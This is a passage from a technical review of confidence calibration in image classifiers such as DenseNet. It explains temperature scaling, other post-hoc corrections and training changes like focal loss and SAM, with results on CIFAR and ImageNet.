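The effect of model size is harder to reconcile with the generalisation gap. In the depth and width experiments, larger ResNets generally had lower test error but higher ECE. If all of them had fitted the training images, the larger ones would have had smaller error gaps and should have had lower limits on their ECE. The smallest networks may not have fitted the training set, which would have kept their gaps small. Alternatively, larger networks may come closer to the limit because their logits grow more. The DenseNet results offer some support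 for this second explanation. On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet-121 from Mukhoti and colleagues came much closer to its limit than the smaller DenseNet-40 did, although it trained for little more than half as many steps. However, the two training recipes also differed in other ways.

The most direct conflict is over architecture. Minderer and colleagues consider architecture a major cause, while Carrell and colleagues found that one bound held for every architecture they tried. Both could be right if some architectures generalise better from the same data, or if architectures differ in how close they come to the bound. Neither possibility would explain an underconfident ConvNeXt, but Carrell and colleagues' claims concern ordinary cross-entropy training, and recent networks use much heavier regularisation.

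### An experiment that could separate them

The explanations predict different results, so researchers could use CIFAR-5m to test them directly on DenseNet. They could train DenseNets with several growth rates and, for each one, a residual network with the same depth and number of parameters. They would train each network both on new images throughout and on a fixed set of 50,000, using the same recipe, several random starting points and no label smoothing. Varying the size of the fixed set would let them compare networks with equal error gaps.

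| Main cause | New images throughout | Repeated images, equal error gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger networks are more overconfident | Larger networks are more overconfident |
| Architecture | Dense and residual networks differ | Dense and residual networks differ |
| Generalisation gap | All networks are nearly calibrated | All networks are about equally overconfident |
| Limited sample | Slight overconfidence that shrinks with more images | Overconfidence depends on parameters per image |

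Carrell and colleagues have run part of this experiment, but they used a ViT to compare new and repeated images, and trained their DenseNet only on repeated ones. CIFAR-5m has 5 million training images, enough for a third of the original DenseNet schedule without repeats.

A test using only CIFAR-10 would take less compute. Researchers could train a DenseNet-40 on half of the training images, freeze its features, and fit a new final classifier to the other half. The classifier would have 25,000 images for its 448 features and couldn't exploit details that the network had memorised from the first half. If most of the overconfidence disappeared, the likely cause would be learning the features and the classifier from the same images. If it remained, the features would be a more likely source, which would strengthen the case for an effect of architecture.

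## Why does dividing the outputs by one number remove most of the error?

Standard training leaves a DenseNet's logits too large. On CIFAR-10 they seem to be too large by about the same factor for every image, so dividing them all by one number, a method called temperature scaling, corrects most of the overconfidence. For DenseNet-40, it lowers the ECE from 3.28 to 0.33 per cent without changing any predicted class.

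### One temperature for every image

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature spreads them more evenly, towards 1/K for each of the K classes. A temperature near zero pushes the predicted class's probability towards 100 per cent. If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 3, 1 and 0, then T = 2 lowers the probability of "cat" from 84 to 63 per cent. Accuracy stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest.

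Guo and colleagues adapted temperature scaling from Platt scaling, a 1999 correction that multiplies a two-class classifier's logit by one number and adds another. The temperature parameter was already common in statistical mechanics, but they knew of no earlier use of it in calibrating a classifier. They keep the temperature, T, at 1 during training, then freeze the network's weights and choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out validation images (5,000 for CIFAR-10).

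### How the fit sets the confidence

With λ for 1/T, the loss on an image of class y is

loss = ln(exp(λz_1) + … + exp(λz_K)) − λz_y

The derivative with respect to λ is p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K − z_y. At the best temperature, this averages zero over the held-out images, so

average of z_y = average of (p_1 z_1 + … + p_K z_K)

The left side is the average logit of the correct class, and the right side is the average logit when each class is weighted by its corrected probability. The loss is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Guo and colleagues report that a standard solver finds the best temperature in about ten steps.

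In the earlier ten-class example with doubled logits, the predicted class has a logit of 10 and the others 0, so confidence is 99.96 per cent, but accuracy on new images is 94.09 per cent. The correct class therefore has a logit of 10 on 94.09 per cent of the held-out images and 0 on the rest, so the left side is 9.409. The right side is 10 times the corrected confidence, since the other nine classes contribute nothing. The two sides match only if the corrected confidence is 94.09 per cent, which requires

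exp(10/T) = 9 × 0.9409 / 0.0591 = 143.3

This gives 10/T = 4.965, so T is about 2.01.

T must be fitted on held-out images, because fitting it to training images, all of which the network classifies correctly, would push T towards zero and make the network even more confident.

Guo and colleagues also derive temperature scaling from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread probabilities that agree with what is known. Here the known facts are the logits and the condition that the two averages match. Let q_ik be the probability of class k for image i. The aim is to maximise the total entropy, −Σ q_ik ln q_ik, while each image's probabilities sum to one and the condition holds. Using a multiplier β_i for each image's sum and λ for the condition, the derivative with respect to q_ik is zero when

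−ln q_ik − 1 + λz_ik + β_i = 0

So q_ik is proportional to exp(λz_ik). Dividing by the sum over the classes gives the softmax with T = 1/λ. Any other set of probabilities that meets the condition is less evenly spread.

The condition also makes the average entropy of the corrected probabilities equal to the average loss on the held-out images. In the ten-class example, both are 0.35 after the correction. When Guo and colleagues tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature kept rising while the uncorrected entropy fell, as we would expect when logits grow.

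### Results for DenseNet

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with other corrections that use the same validation images:

- Histogram binning sorts the probabilities for a class into bins and replaces each one with the share of images in its bin that belong to the class.
- Isotonic regression also chooses the bin boundaries, and requires the new probabilities never to fall as the old ones rise.
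- Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own number and adds a constant, which takes 20 parameters for ten classes.
- Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant, which takes 110.

The table gives results for DenseNet-40 on the CIFAR datasets and DenseNet-161 on ImageNet.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) | ImageNet ECE (%) |
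|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 0.2228 | 10.37 | 26.45 | 6.28 |
| Histogram binning | 0.44 | 0.2120 | 2.68 | 34.78 | 4.52 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.61 | 0.1969 | 4.51 | 26.73 | 5.18 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.33 | 0.1750 | 1.18 | 26.45 | 1.99 |
| Vector scaling | 0.41 | 0.1757 | 1.09 | 26.25 | 2.24 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.41 | 0.1760 | 21.87 | 36.14 | – |

The corrected DenseNet-40's ECE of 0.33 per cent is no higher than chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated network on 10,000 images, so ECE can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't show that temperature scaling works better than histogram binning or vector scaling here.

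The difference is clearer in the NLL, which histogram binning barely lowers because it gives every image in a bin the same probability. Binning also corrects each class separately, which can change the predicted class. This adds 21 errors on CIFAR-10 and 833 on CIFAR-100.

Temperature scaling removes nine tenths of DenseNet-40's ECE on CIFAR-10 but only about a fifth of its loss. Most of the remaining loss depends on how well the network separates the classes, which temperature scaling can't improve.

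Matrix scaling fails on CIFAR-100 because it has 10,100 parameters and overfits the 5,000 images used to fit them. It could reproduce temperature scaling exactly by giving each class's own logit a weight of 1/T and setting all other parameters to zero. On ImageNet it would need about a million parameters, and the fit didn't converge. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) adds a penalty on the weights that mix classes and on the constants. With that penalty, matrix scaling gave another DenseNet-40 an ECE of 2.20 per cent on CIFAR-100, still worse than the 0.90 per cent from temperature scaling.

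Temperature scaling leaves some error on CIFAR-100. For Guo and colleagues' DenseNet-40, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, fell only from 21.52 to 19.40 per cent, although the bin with the 19.40 per cent gap can hold at most 6 per cent of the test images. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) estimates the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to large gaps. For a DenseNet-40 after temperature scaling, the estimate is 5.20 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 4.26 to 5.99, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining error.

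### What a single factor can correct

One temperature works well when the logits of all images are too large by the same factor. This invented example compares two ten-class networks. Both give the predicted class a logit of 10 for half of the images and 5 for the other half, and give every other class a logit of zero.

| Network | Logit | Accuracy (%) | Confidence before (%) | Best T | Confidence after (%) |
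|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 94.3 | 99.96 | 2.00 | 94.3 |
| A | 5 | 57.5 | 94.3 | 2.00 | 57.5 |
| B | 10 | 98.0 | 99.96 | 1.23 | 99.7 |
| B | 5 | 90.0 | 94.3 | 1.23 | 86.5 |

Network A's logits are all twice as large as they should be, so one temperature corrects both groups exactly. In network B, the larger logits need a temperature of 1.64 and the smaller ones 1.14. The best single temperature leaves the first group overconfident and makes the second underconfident, so the ECE falls only from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent.

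On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 behaves much more like network A. Vector scaling can give each class its own factor, but Guo and colleagues found that the fitted factors were nearly equal and concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". Letting the temperature vary between images doesn't help much either. *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration* (2023) includes a version that computes a separate temperature for each image. For a DenseNet-40, its ECE was 0.95 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.96 and 0.97 per cent for a single temperature.

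The best temperature depends on the network and the data. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) found that it was 1.47 for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 but 1.02 for one on ImageNet, which therefore needed almost no correction.

The differences in calibration error between training methods also come largely from the scale of the logits. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares several methods on the CIFAR datasets, with ECEs from 2.2 to 6.3 per cent before temperature scaling and from 0.5 to 1.1 per cent after it. The networks still differed in loss, so the training method affected more than the size of the logits.

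The fact that dividing by one temperature works is consistent with the explanation that training keeps enlarging the logits, but doesn't prove it. In the logistic regression that Bai and colleagues studied, part of the overconfidence comes from weights that point in slightly the wrong direction. The true frequencies are still close to what smaller scores would give, so dividing the scores by one number would correct most of that error too.

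### Newer corrections

Temperature scaling remains a standard baseline. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) compares its method with temperature scaling and several other methods on networks that include DenseNet-121.

Wenjian Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper on h-calibration has the broadest comparison on DenseNet, testing 20 earlier corrections. Its own method applies an increasing curve to the logits, which keeps the predicted class unchanged. The method fits this curve with a new objective, which sorts the probabilities of all classes and images, takes each run of about 200 neighbouring values, and compares their average with how often those classes were correct.

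The results come from a public benchmark that used a different trained DenseNet-40, with accuracies of 92.42 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70.00 per cent on CIFAR-100. This network is less accurate and more overconfident than the one Guo and colleagues trained, so its corrected ECEs aren't directly comparable with their 0.33 and 1.18 per cent. The table converts the benchmark's ECEs from fractions (such as 0.0095) to per cent.

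| Correction | DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-161, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 21.16 | 5.72 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.94 |
| Vector scaling | 1.14 | 1.61 | 2.77 |
| Matrix scaling with penalty | 1.92 | 3.47 | 5.81 |
| Scaling of class-wise losses | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.93 |
| Order-preserving curve | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| h-calibration | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

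On CIFAR-10, h-calibration's ECE is 0.10 points lower than temperature scaling's, a difference too small to be reliable with 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling has the lower ECE. Across all 15 combinations of network and dataset in the paper, h-calibration's average ECE is 1.02 per cent and temperature scaling's is 1.91 per cent, but most of that difference comes from datasets other than CIFAR.

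On ImageNet, temperature scaling leaves about a third of DenseNet-161's ECE, while h-calibration and the order-preserving curve leave less than a fifth. The latter two methods can shrink large logits by a different factor from small ones, which is what network B needed. For DenseNet-161, h-calibration's new objective seems to matter less than the flexible curve. When Wenjian Huang and colleagues fitted the same family of curves by squared error, the ECE was 0.81 per cent, slightly lower than with their own objective.

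Temperature scaling brings less improvement on measures that cover more than the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the benchmark DenseNet-40's ECE by 83 per cent. A class-wise error that ignores very small probabilities falls by 60 per cent, from 0.061 to 0.025, and h-calibration does no better. When the error is measured over all ten probabilities, temperature scaling lowers it by 38 per cent, h-calibration by 56 and isotonic regression by 61. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) reports a similar result for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, where temperature scaling removed 44 per cent of the error on a calibration measure based on the loss.

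### Dependence on the held-out images

Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test images come from the same source. They choose the temperature to match the network's confidence to its accuracy on the validation images, so the network is still overconfident on harder images.

Even with images from the same source, the fit has a sampling error. In the ten-class example, accuracy on 5,000 validation images has a standard deviation of 0.33 points, and this error carries over to the corrected confidence. With 500 images, the standard deviation would be about one point. That is still much smaller than the overconfidence of an uncorrected DenseNet, so a few hundred images can be enough for a useful correction. Methods with many parameters need far more images.

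### Individual images

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that gives many patients a 60 per cent risk of cancer. If 60 per cent of them have cancer, the classifier is calibrated at that level. But if everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20 per cent of the other half do, the 60 per cent figure is wrong for every patient.

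They divide the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss comes from differences in the true probabilities among cases that receive the same prediction. For squared error, it is the variance of those probabilities. In the cancer example this is 0.16, since the true probability in each half is 0.4 away from the average. Irreducible loss remains even if every prediction equals the true probability. Berta and colleagues' refinement error is the sum of grouping loss and irreducible loss.

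Temperature scaling can't reduce grouping loss. If two images have the same ten probabilities before the correction, they have the same ten afterwards, even if one is much easier to classify than the other. Reducing grouping loss would require information about the image that the probabilities don't contain.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because each image usually has only one label, which isn't enough to determine its true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They take images with similar confidence and use a decision tree to divide them into regions according to the network's internal features. They then compare accuracy between the regions on separate images, correcting for chance and for the width of the confidence bins. If two equal regions at 70 per cent confidence have accuracies of 60 and 80 per cent, the grouping loss is at least 0.01.

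They tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The loss was substantial on paintings, toys and other renditions of the same classes, even after isotonic regression corrected the average confidence. The result on ordinary photographs is mildly reassuring for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 test images. But the method gives only a lower bound on the loss, so it can't rule out differences the decision tree failed to find.

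### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is another way to express uncertainty. It returns a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. For each image, a program scores every class, giving less plausible classes higher scores. It sets a threshold using the correct classes' scores on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

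If the new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the sets contain the correct class at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however poorly calibrated the network is. The rate can still be much lower for some classes than for others. Adaptive methods try to even this out by ranking the classes from most to least probable and scoring each class by adding its probability to those of all the classes ranked above it.

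Dabah and Tirer measured the effect of temperature scaling on such sets. The table gives their results for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 with a coverage target of 90 per cent. The coverage gap is the average distance from that target among the 5 per cent of classes furthest from it.

| Score | Average set size before | Average set size after | Coverage gap before (points) | Coverage gap after (points) |
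|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the class's probability | 2.13 | 2.06 | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| Cumulative probability | 4.26 | 6.51 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Cumulative, with a penalty on large sets | 2.98 | 4.27 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90 per cent in every case. With cumulative scores, temperature scaling made coverage more even across classes but enlarged the prediction sets by 43 to 53 per cent. Dabah and Tirer found the larger sets surprising.

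The cat, dog and ship example shows how a higher temperature can enlarge a set. At T = 1, the cumulative scores are 0.84, 0.96 and 1, so with a threshold of 0.9 the set contains only "cat". At T = 2, the scores are 0.63, 0.86 and 1, so with the same threshold it contains "cat" and "dog". Temperature scaling also lowers the scores on the held-out images, and therefore the threshold, but for DenseNet-121 this didn't fully offset the growth. A user who wants calibrated confidence and small sets can use one temperature for the reported confidence and another for building the sets.

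## Can training be changed so that no correction is needed?

Several changes to training make a DenseNet much less overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the best of them reach about the same ECE as standard training followed by temperature scaling. Some of these changes also make it harder to tell the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

Temperature scaling is the fair comparison for a new training method because it takes very little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged. A new method is worthwhile only if its advantage over temperature scaling outweighs the compute needed to retrain the network and any loss of accuracy.

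### Softer targets

Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class, which in standard training is exactly one. In the version that Mukhoti and colleagues use, the correct class gets a target of 1 − α and the other K − 1 classes share the rest equally. The loss on an image of class y becomes

loss = −(1 − α) ln p_y − (α/(K − 1)) Σ ln p_j

where the sum runs over the other classes j. With ten classes and α = 0.05, the targets are 95 per cent for the correct class and 0.56 per cent for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct class's logit is ln(171) = 5.14 above the rest, and a wider gap raises it.

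The weakness of this method is that it fixes α in advance, whereas accuracy on new images depends on the dataset. A network that fits these targets has a confidence near 95 per cent, which is about right for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 but much too high on CIFAR-100, where it classifies about 76 per cent of images correctly. This probably explains why label smoothing cut a DenseNet-121's ECE from 4.52 to 1.88 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only from 20.98 to 12.89 per cent on CIFAR-100.

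Mixup softens the targets by blending pairs of training images. For each pair, the program draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

x = λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b
loss = −λ ln p_a − (1 − λ) ln p_b

where p_a and p_b are the probabilities that the network gives to the two images' classes. For a blend of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog, the loss is lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. The network also hardly ever receives the same blend twice, which makes memorising harder. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup lowered a DenseNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 2.96 to 1.39 per cent.

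### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the target at one but gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the correct class,

loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

With γ = 0, focal loss is cross-entropy. Researchers first used focal loss in object detection to handle classes of very unequal size. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed it for calibration after finding that late training mostly makes a network more confident in its mistakes.

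They show that focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

The table gives this factor for γ = 3.

| Probability of the correct class | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 |
| 25% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.004 |
| 99% | 0.000004 |

Focal loss gives a larger gradient than cross-entropy on images that the network gets badly wrong, and almost none once the probability of the correct class reaches 90 per cent. A larger γ strengthens the effect, but from about γ = 7 the gradient nearly vanishes at a probability of 50 per cent, so training stalls before the correct class has a high probability. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend γ = 5 for images whose correct class has a probability below 20 per cent and γ = 3 for the rest.

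The probabilities that minimise focal loss are generally not the true ones. In the earlier example of 100 indistinguishable images, 80 of cats and 20 of dogs, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 80 per cent, but focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 59 per cent. Focal loss would therefore make a network underconfident if the network couldn't memorise its training labels. In a DenseNet, which can memorise them, this bias offsets some of the overconfidence that memorising causes.

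The two effects don't always balance. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks to sort film reviews into two classes. The ECE was 7.37 per cent with cross-entropy and 16.05 per cent with focal loss at γ = 3. The best temperature for the focal-loss network was 0.5, which confirms that it was underconfident.

The Brier loss, which dates from 1950, works in a similar way. It is the sum of the squared differences between the network's probabilities and the targets of one and zero. With two classes, its gradient shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)² as p approaches one, while cross-entropy's shrinks only in proportion to 1 − p. The true probabilities minimise the Brier loss, so it doesn't have focal loss's bias.

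### Penalising the calibration error itself

A more direct approach is to add a measure of calibration error to the training loss. ECE is poorly suited to this because it can jump when a prediction crosses from one bin into the next, and gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly.

Aviral Kumar and colleagues proposed a measure without bins in 2018, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). Let r_i be the confidence of prediction i, and let c_i be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a batch of m images,

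MMCE² = (1/m²) Σ (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) k(r_i, r_j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of images. The kernel k is close to one when two confidences are similar and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the network is overconfident at some level, the differences c − r at that level are negative on average. Their products are then positive on average, which raises the measure. Under perfect calibration, the errors at each level tend to cancel out.

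Soft-binned ECE, which Archit Karandikar and colleagues proposed in 2021, assigns each prediction partly to every bin. A prediction with confidence r belongs to bin m with a share proportional to exp(−(r − b_m)²/τ), where b_m is the centre of the bin and a larger τ spreads the prediction more evenly across the bins. A prediction on the border between two bins counts equally towards both.

Both penalties have the same problem when they are computed on training images. Once a DenseNet classifies all of those images correctly, every c_i is 1, and the only way to lower the penalty is to raise confidence towards 100 per cent, which cross-entropy already encourages. The penalty doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy that appears on new images. This is a likely reason MMCE failed on DenseNet-121, where the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 5.10 per cent with the penalty and 4.52 per cent without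 it.

Computing the penalty on held-out images would avoid the problem, but it would leave fewer images for training. Temperature scaling makes good use of the same held-out images with much less computation.

### DenseNet-121 with and without a correction

The table gives Mukhoti and colleagues' results for DenseNet-121. They chose each temperature to minimize ECE rather than loss on validation images, because they found this gave stronger baselines. Column T gives the temperature chosen for CIFAR-10.

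| Training loss | CIFAR-10 error (%) | ECE (%) | T | ECE after scaling (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) | ECE (%) | ECE after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.00 | 4.52 | 2.4 | 1.31 | 24.52 | 20.98 | 4.27 |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE | 5.41 | 5.10 | 2.5 | 1.61 | 24.00 | 19.13 | 3.06 |
| Label smoothing | 5.09 | 1.88 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 24.05 | 12.89 | 7.52 |
| Brier loss | 5.11 | 1.53 | 1.0 | 1.53 | 23.75 | 5.17 | 2.29 |
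| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 5.33 | 1.32 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 23.25 | 4.15 | 1.25 |
| Focal loss, varying γ | 5.46 | 1.22 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 22.67 | 3.73 | 1.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained using focal loss with varying γ needs no correction, since its best temperature is 1. But its ECE of 1.22 per cent is only 0.09 points below that of the cross-entropy network after temperature scaling, a difference too small to be meaningful on 10,000 images. The focal-loss network also made 46 more errors, although that could be variation between runs.

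Focal loss does better on CIFAR-100. Without correction, the network trained with it has a slightly lower ECE than the corrected cross-entropy network and makes 185 fewer errors. Temperature scaling lowers its ECE from 3.73 to 1.31 per cent, so correction is still worthwhile. However, the cross-entropy baseline is unusually poor, since other groups' DenseNets were much better calibrated on this dataset, both before and after temperature scaling.

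ECE doesn't capture all of the difference between these losses. When Vasilev and D'yakonov tested the released CIFAR-10 networks, they also measured the cross-entropy loss (NLL). After temperature scaling, it was 0.216 for the network trained with cross-entropy and 0.181 for one trained with focal loss at γ = 2, although the two were equally accurate. Focal loss had therefore improved the probabilities in a way that adjusting a single temperature couldn't. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, lowered the cross-entropy network's loss to 0.198, which closed about half of the gap. Label smoothing did worst, with a loss of 0.306 both before and after scaling.

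### A slower final layer

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, leave the loss alone and change the learning rates. After each batch, the program computes the cross-entropy gradient as usual. It then updates the final layer's weights with a learning rate λ_c and all other weights with a higher rate λ_f:

final layer: w ← w − λ_c g
all other layers: w ← w − λ_f g

where g is the gradient for the weight in question. (Their experiments use Adam, an optimiser that also adjusts the step for each weight.) On CIFAR-10, they set λ_f to 0.001 and λ_c to 0.00005, so the final layer learns 20 times more slowly. On CIFAR-100, it learns 100 times more slowly.

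The method is derived from a two-player game in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The final layer is the leader, and its weights change slowly enough for the other layers to adapt to each change. The theory doesn't guarantee that these updates reach the best solution of the game. It's also not obvious why they would prevent overconfidence, since both players lower the same loss on the same training images. Updating the final layer slowly limits how fast its weights can enlarge the logits, but the features can still grow.

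The main experiments use a ResNet-101, and the appendix adds a Wide ResNet-28 with ten times the usual number of feature maps. Another test uses a vision transformer. None of the experiments uses a DenseNet. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | ResNet-101, CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | NLL | ResNet-101, CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) | NLL | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
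| Standard training | 90.5 | 0.64 | 65.0 | 2.98 | 69.5 | 2.33 |
| Standard, then temperature scaling | 90.5 | 0.38 | 65.0 | 1.78 | 69.5 | 1.44 |
| Standard, then matrix scaling | 90.7 | 0.28 | 46.4 | 19.10 | 54.8 | 21.89 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1 | 0.43 | 65.8 | 1.58 | 73.6 | 1.26 |
| Slow final layer | 89.9 | 0.38 | 70.5 | 1.08 | 67.9 | 1.19 |

On CIFAR-10, the slow final layer ties with temperature scaling. Matrix scaling does much better than either, with an ECE of 0.73 per cent compared with 5.32 per cent for the slow final layer. On CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling fails to converge, the slow final layer gives the ResNet-101 a much lower loss and 5 points more accuracy. The Wide ResNet, however, is less accurate with the slow final layer than with standard training. The vision transformer, tested on CIFAR-10, has a loss of 0.76 with either the slow final layer or temperature scaling.

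The temperature scaling baseline makes the CIFAR-100 result less convincing. Temperature scaling lowered the ResNet-101's ECE only from 26.6 to 18.9 per cent. A well-fitted temperature should bring average confidence close to accuracy, so the fit probably stopped short of the best value.

The other is the training schedule. In the runs where the final layer had a lower learning rate, Kalampalikis and colleagues cut both learning rates tenfold every 10 epochs. After 40 epochs the higher rate had fallen to 0.0000001, so the network learned almost nothing in the remaining 260. They trained the standard networks at a rate of 0.0001, apparently without these cuts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from effectively training for a very short time. Choosing every network's best epoch on validation images should have reduced this advantage. A run with the same schedule and a single learning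 rate would show how much of it remains.

The method is most practical for networks with many outputs. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained one to recognise 40 facial attributes, each of which would otherwise need its own temperature. The slow final layer raised average accuracy from 89.9 to 90.8 per cent with no extra parameters, although 40 separate temperatures still gave a lower calibration error.

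### Calibration and the detection of errors

People often use a network's confidence to decide which predictions someone should check. This works only if the network's wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. The invented networks in the table each classify 1,000 images and get 950 right.

| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 99.9% on 900 images, all right | 96% on 500 images, 480 right |
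| Lower confidence | 90% on 100 images, 50 right | 94% on 500 images, 470 right |
| ECE | 4.1% | 0% |
| Errors found by checking 100 of the least confident | 50 | 6 on average |

A doctor with time to check 100 cases would find all of network C's errors but only about six of network D's, even though network D is perfectly calibrated and network C is overconfident.

Zhu and colleagues argue that many calibration methods make a network more like network D. These methods lower confidence on all images, including the easy ones, and so erase some of the information about which images are hard. That would explain why all five methods they tested on the DenseNet made its wrong predictions harder to spot.

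The size of the harm depends on how someone uses the confidence. If a user accepts only the most confident predictions and leaves the rest to a person, the DenseNet's error rate on the accepted predictions, averaged over every share the user might accept, was 0.62 per cent with standard training, 0.72 with focal loss, 0.86 with mixup and 1.94 with label smoothing. The differences were small when the threshold was low enough to accept 95 per cent of the right predictions. The user would then also accept 38 per cent of the standard network's wrong predictions, and between 38 and 42 per cent of the other networks'. Label smoothing therefore does most of its harm among the most confident predictions, which matters to a hospital that automates only its clearest cases.

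Temperature scaling mostly avoids this problem, but it doesn't help to find errors either. With more than two classes, it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has a logit of 4 for its top class and 0 for the other nine, while another has two leading logits only 0.2 apart and the rest far below. At T = 1, their confidences are 86 and 55 per cent. At T = 2, they are 45 and 52 per cent, so the second image now ranks higher. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on validation images made error detection slightly worse overall. Choosing the temperature on the test images themselves improved it only negligibly.

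Mukhoti and colleagues also object that temperature scaling lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. With temperature scaling applied in both cases, two of their ResNets were more confident on CIFAR-10 when trained with focal loss than with cross-entropy. If focal loss separated right from wrong predictions better, that would be a good reason to prefer it, but in the DenseNet results it did no better at this than standard training.

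Better calibration doesn't have to make errors harder to find, as Zhu and colleagues themselves point out. If network C reported 50 per cent instead of 90 on its 100 uncertain images, its ECE would fall to 0.1 per cent and the doctor would still find every error. They looked for training methods that improve both properties and tested them on a DenseNet:

- Correctness ranking loss (CRL) trains the network to rank images by how often it has classified them correctly so far in training.
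- SAM, the optimiser that looks for weights around which the loss stays low, makes predictions less sensitive to small changes in the weights.
- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the average of the weights from many points in training.

The reason for trying SAM and SWA is that a right answer with a wide margin over the other classes stays right when the weights change slightly. Training that favours this stability should keep confidence high on right answers and lower it on doubtful ones. In the table, separation is the chance that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

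| Training | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10 separation (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 separation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.96 | 92.9 | 9.04 | 86.5 |
| CRL | 0.95 | 93.6 | 5.38 | 87.2 |
| SAM | 1.37 | 94.6 | 5.91 | 87.0 |
| SWA | 1.13 | 94.3 | 4.89 | 87.3 |
| SAM and SWA | 0.52 | 94.9 | 3.16 | 87.8 |

Trained with both SAM and SWA, the DenseNet has an ECE on CIFAR-10 only slightly higher than a perfectly calibrated network would get by chance, with no correction after training. Zhu and colleagues observed that a ResNet-110's separation got worse late in standard training while its accuracy was still improving. Combining SAM and SWA also counters this problem.

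CIFAR-100 remains harder, with the DenseNet still at an ECE of 3.16 per cent. For a Wide ResNet, the combination only lowered the ECE from 7.19 to 6.07 per cent. SAM also computes two gradients at every step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training, while fitting a temperature takes almost none.

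## How confident is a DenseNet about images unlike its training data?

A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 is often about as confident in pictures of other things as in pictures of its ten classes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) set a confidence threshold that 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images passed. Between 34 and 41 per cent of photographs of other objects and scenes also passed it, depending on the collection. The paper's method, ODIN, lowered that share to between 4 and 9 per cent.

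### What a calibration measurement covers

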